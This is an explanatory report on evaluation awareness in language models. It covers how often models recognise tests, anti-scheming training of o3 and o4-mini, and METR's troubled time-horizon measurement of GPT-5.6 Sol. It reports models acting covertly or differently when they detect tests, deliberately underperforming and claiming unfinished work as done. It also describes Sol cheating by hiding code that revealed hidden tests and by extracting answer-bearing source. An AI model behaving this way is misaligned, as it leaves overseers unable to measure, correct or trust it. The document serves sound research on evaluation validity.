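A model can also recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats recognising a test as a capability and acting on it as a propensity, and measures only recognition. Recognition makes a score misleading when it changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes cases in which models correctly guessed the purpose of a test and misbehaved anyway.

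### How well models tell tests from ordinary use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to a summary by Li and colleagues. Needham's human baseline was 0.92 overall, so the models did well above chance but not yet as well as people.

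Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 mostly newer models. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript and used the share of "test" answers as the model's rating of that transcript. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The transcripts differ from Needham's, so the scores do not show how close the newer models have come to human performance.

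These figures depend on how the researchers set up the measurement. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for each model. The source of the "real" transcripts also mattered. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. A model could also give conflicting answers about the same transcript. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind some coding tasks from a benchmark, it almost never answered "test", but it usually did when they asked about the tasks' origin.

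Direct questions probably overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted, though a model could also answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it depends only on the order of the ratings, so it stays the same if asking the question raises the ratings of test and real transcripts equally.

We can calculate how much a given level of recognition matters for a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests.

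| Tests recognised | Real conversations mistaken for tests | Misbehaviour in use | Misbehaviour in tests | Expected cases in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.80% | 0.20% | 6 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.3 |

The first row represents moderate test recognition, with an AUROC of roughly 0.88. The tests understate the problem by a factor of four, but testers would probably still see it. In the second row, recognition is near-perfect and testers would most likely see nothing, which can make the measurement useless.

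### Whether larger models recognise tests better

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that the ability to recognise tests follows a power law in model size, much as loss does. They examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. On each, they used a linear probe (a simple formula that reads a property from a model's activations) to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe's signal grew with model size across four families. They left out a fifth family, Qwen, which did not follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data.

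In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. He also asked the models directly whether each of 400 items came from a test.

| Model | Parameters | Internal signal (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
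| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

As model size increased, the signal rose and fell in Qwen and fell steadily in Gemma. Leaving out Qwen had resembled a ceteris paribus clause with an independent explanation for the exception. Manek checked that explanation on the data set both studies used, and neither of his two checks found signs of simple memorisation. The power law therefore fails as a universal claim, although it may describe the models to which Chaudhary and colleagues fitted it. Li and colleagues found an improvement in newer models, but this does not restore the universal claim because those models differ in their training as well as their size.

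### Recognition that models do not put into words

Manek's table also shows that a strong internal signal need not lead to correct answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap between internal signals and what models write unprompted. In six open models, a probe separated test prompts from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model recognised it was being tested. Prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign.

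Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style as well as purpose, so the probe may partly detect style. Heidari and colleagues addressed this indirectly by adding the probe's direction to the activations of four of the models as they generated text. This made remarks about being tested more common in at least three of them, which suggests that the direction is related to testing.

Developers report similar gaps in commercial models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic method that translates activations into words. It detected signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts.

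The number of times models say they are being tested is a poor measure of whether they are recognising tests more often. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trade news site Forkast reports that they fell between two OpenAI models, from 43% of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often.

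### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train o3 and o4-mini to stop taking covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers taught the models a short set of rules, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 scenarios, which other researchers had built separately from the training scenarios.

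| Measure | o3, before / after | o4-mini, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% / 0.4% | 8.7% / 0.3% |
| Explicit reasoning about being evaluated | 2.3% / 4.5% | 0.9% / 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, but explicit reasoning about being evaluated became more common. To test whether this reasoning mattered, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Covert actions increased when they removed the reasoning about evaluation and decreased when they inserted it, so recognising the test was one cause of o3's good behaviour during it.

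If the samples are comparable, explicit recognition of the test explains at most about a third of the fall in covert action for o3 and two-thirds for o4-mini. These limits assume that, after training, each model would have acted covertly in every sample where it mentioned being evaluated, had it not explicitly recognised the test. The rate for o3 would then have been at most 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, compared with 13% before training. For o4-mini, it would have been at most 5.8%, compared with 8.7%. The figures do not limit how much of the fall could be due to recognition that the models did not put into words.

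There is good evidence that training reduced covert actions in these tests, but not that it reduced them thirtyfold in ordinary use. The results could come from a model that has stopped acting covertly or from one that acts covertly only when it detects no test, just as Goodman's emeralds are both green and grue before time *t*. OpenAI also tested the trained model on conversations representative of real use, where the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. Deception in these conversations mostly means claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. This test used a different method, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the improvement was much smaller on the more realistic material.

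Training for ability alone can also make models recognise tests more often. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Explicit reasoning about being evaluated appeared in 2.0% of the early version's samples and 20.6% of the late version's. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) later studied the same run using a broader category, any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's story. This kind of reasoning also became more common, even in a scenario where the total amount of reasoning hardly changed.

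More reasoning about grading or oversight did not reliably produce better behaviour. In one scenario, high scores on a knowledge test would prevent the model's release. Between the late version of that run and the released o3, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, while misaligned actions (here, deliberate underperformance) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another scenario, which tempted the model to falsify a log, the reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons for acting well or had stopped writing down the old ones.

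### One model and three time horizons

Cheating can distort a measurement of ability even more than recognition distorts a measurement of disposition. METR, a nonprofit research group, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes, not how long the model runs. METR fits a curve of roughly the form

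P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

to the results, where *t* is the length of a task, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, and called the result on trend. Seven months later, the horizon would be about 5 hours on the slower trend and about 14 hours on the faster one.

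METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

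| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

To see how a few results can move the estimate so far, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 8 hours and ten that take 30 hours, and cheats on two of the shorter tasks and five of the longer ones.

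| Treatment of cheating | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 30-hour tasks | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 11 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 6 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 21 hours |
| Count as success | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 240 hours |

In the last row, the model succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks. The horizon is then far longer than any task in the test, and its value depends on the slope between two nearly equal success rates.

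METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Each way of treating the cheating attempts has a different flaw as a measure of what Sol can do by legitimate means. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with solving problems that it avoided. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and there is no reason to think that the remaining tasks are typical. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon with different instructions.

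The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how often Sol completes a task *as instructed*. It gives a result of 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But this figure measures what Sol does under particular instructions, not the most it can do.

METR still judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was sensible, since a horizon of 270 hours would have required doubling about once a month since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But because METR used the trend to judge the measurement, the measurement cannot also count as confirmation of the trend. The interval from 5 to 40 hours also includes the horizons predicted by both doubling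 times, so even the most cautious estimate could not distinguish between them.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It said that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the monitor less informative, because the training may remove the visible signs of misconduct and leave the misconduct itself. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

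### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to decide which conclusions survive when a model behaves differently in tests. They define the evaluation differential as

ED = P(test) − P(use),

where P is the rate of some behaviour on the same tasks under test-like and ordinary conditions. The definition does not require the model to be aware of anything, only that its behaviour depends on the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, found a gap of 24 percentage points on its measure of sycophancy between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways.

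They distinguish three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* means that the test measures the intended property, which Claude undermined on BrowseComp by using the answer key. *Ecological validity* means that the conditions resemble ordinary use. *Inference validity* concerns which claims the results support. A test can have one kind of validity and lack another, as when a laboratory exercise measures deception correctly but is quite unlike an office.

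They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose that half the trials take place under test-like conditions and half under ordinary ones. A model that behaves well in every test-like trial and in no ordinary trial scores 50%, as does a model that behaves well in half the trials under each condition. The first model has a differential of 1 and the second has a differential of 0, but more trials would not distinguish them unless someone reported the results for each condition separately. Most benchmarks are worse still, because they include no trials under ordinary conditions.

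The effect of a differential depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Effect of a differential |
|---|---|
| The model can do X | The claim stands for the test conditions |
| The model does X at a certain rate | The claim weakens, perhaps to an upper or lower limit |
| The model does X less often than a safety threshold | A large enough differential makes the claim false |
| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | The claim remains undetermined and should carry less weight |

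In their example of a claim about a threshold, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and its developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% + 20% = 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test. The 20 points are an assumption. OpenAI and Apollo's experiment shows that recognising the test lowered the measured rate, but they did not measure the same scenarios in ordinary use, so their results do not give the real differential.

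This limits the framework, because to show that a claim about a threshold is false, an auditor must estimate how the model behaves in use, and anyone with a good estimate could compare it with the threshold directly. The framework is more useful when only the direction of the differential is known. If the test makes misconduct more likely than ordinary use does, the measured rate is an upper limit on the rate in use. But tests for covert behaviour often affect the rate in both directions. They put the model in situations where deception would help it, which raises the rate, and they look like tests, which lowers it. Without knowing which effect is larger, an auditor cannot say whether the measured rate is too high or too low. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the framework only to published incidents, and they describe a new audit with a leading developer as the next step.

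### Systems that keep learning after the test

The methods described so far assume that the model people use is the one that was tested. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release and later replace it with a new version, which they can test again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a system whose parameters change continually as people use it, unlike those of a chatbot that only looks up notes on earlier conversations.

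The article describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then changes in three ways, without anyone attacking it. It learns about software vulnerabilities from legitimate security researchers, so the test of its dangerous knowledge goes out of date. It learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and gradually refuses less. It may also become more cautious in conversations that resemble formal tests than in others.

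Continually testing the system would not fully solve the problem, because the system could learn from the tests too. The article suggests logging every update, keeping the parts that learn separate from those that maintain safety, and requiring a new evaluation when the system has drifted too far from its tested state. The last proposal depends on how one measures drift, because a model's average loss can barely change while its response to rare, dangerous requests changes completely, as the calculation about scaling laws showed.

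The article acknowledges that continual learning is not yet used at scale in leading models, and its proposals remain undeveloped. It discusses what a test result could mean for a system that keeps learning, but does not measure how fast such a system would drift. Until someone measures this, reports of test results for these systems should include the test date.

### Making tests informative again

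One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI researchers did this by taking real conversations, removing the assistant's last reply and having a new model write another. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, models recognised these as tests far less often than they did ordinary pre-release tests, and the method uncovered a form of cheating in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI called "calculator hacking".

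The rest of each conversation is still in the style of the model that wrote it. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the identity of the original model still affected whether models judged the conversation to be real. Replacing recent messages therefore leaves clues behind, though this does not show that models recognise these conversations as tests. Ordinary conversations also seldom give a model the chance to do serious harm, so they provide little evidence of how it would behave if it had one.

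Researchers can also deliberately change how often a model recognises a test and see whether its behaviour changes. The edits to o3's reasoning did this, and they are the best evidence that the method can expose a misleading result. Other researchers alter a model's activations instead. In one case that Longterm Wiki describes, this reduced explicit recognition from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0%, the rate in the ordinary test, to between 1% and 9%.

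It is difficult to change a model's recognition of the test without changing anything else, as Woodward's conditions for an intervention require. Strong changes to activations can damage a model, and Heidari and colleagues found that some settings made one model return empty answers. A change that weakens recognition might also make misconduct more likely in some other way. Researchers can check for this by making random changes of the same size and by testing whether different ways of reducing recognition have similar effects. Even if only recognition changes, the test may still differ from ordinary use in other ways.

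Records of real use avoid that problem. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of its models' internal use with uncovering relevant incidents, which is direct evidence that such records reveal misconduct. They can also show how common a pattern is outside tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. People reviewed only the cases that a monitor had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

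A developer could combine these methods by randomly sampling tasks from real use, replaying them as tests and comparing the model's behaviour in the two settings. This would estimate the difference in behaviour on common tasks. For rare and dangerous actions, there may be no records to compare until the harm has happened, so testers would still have to build scenarios and vary the clues that reveal them as tests.
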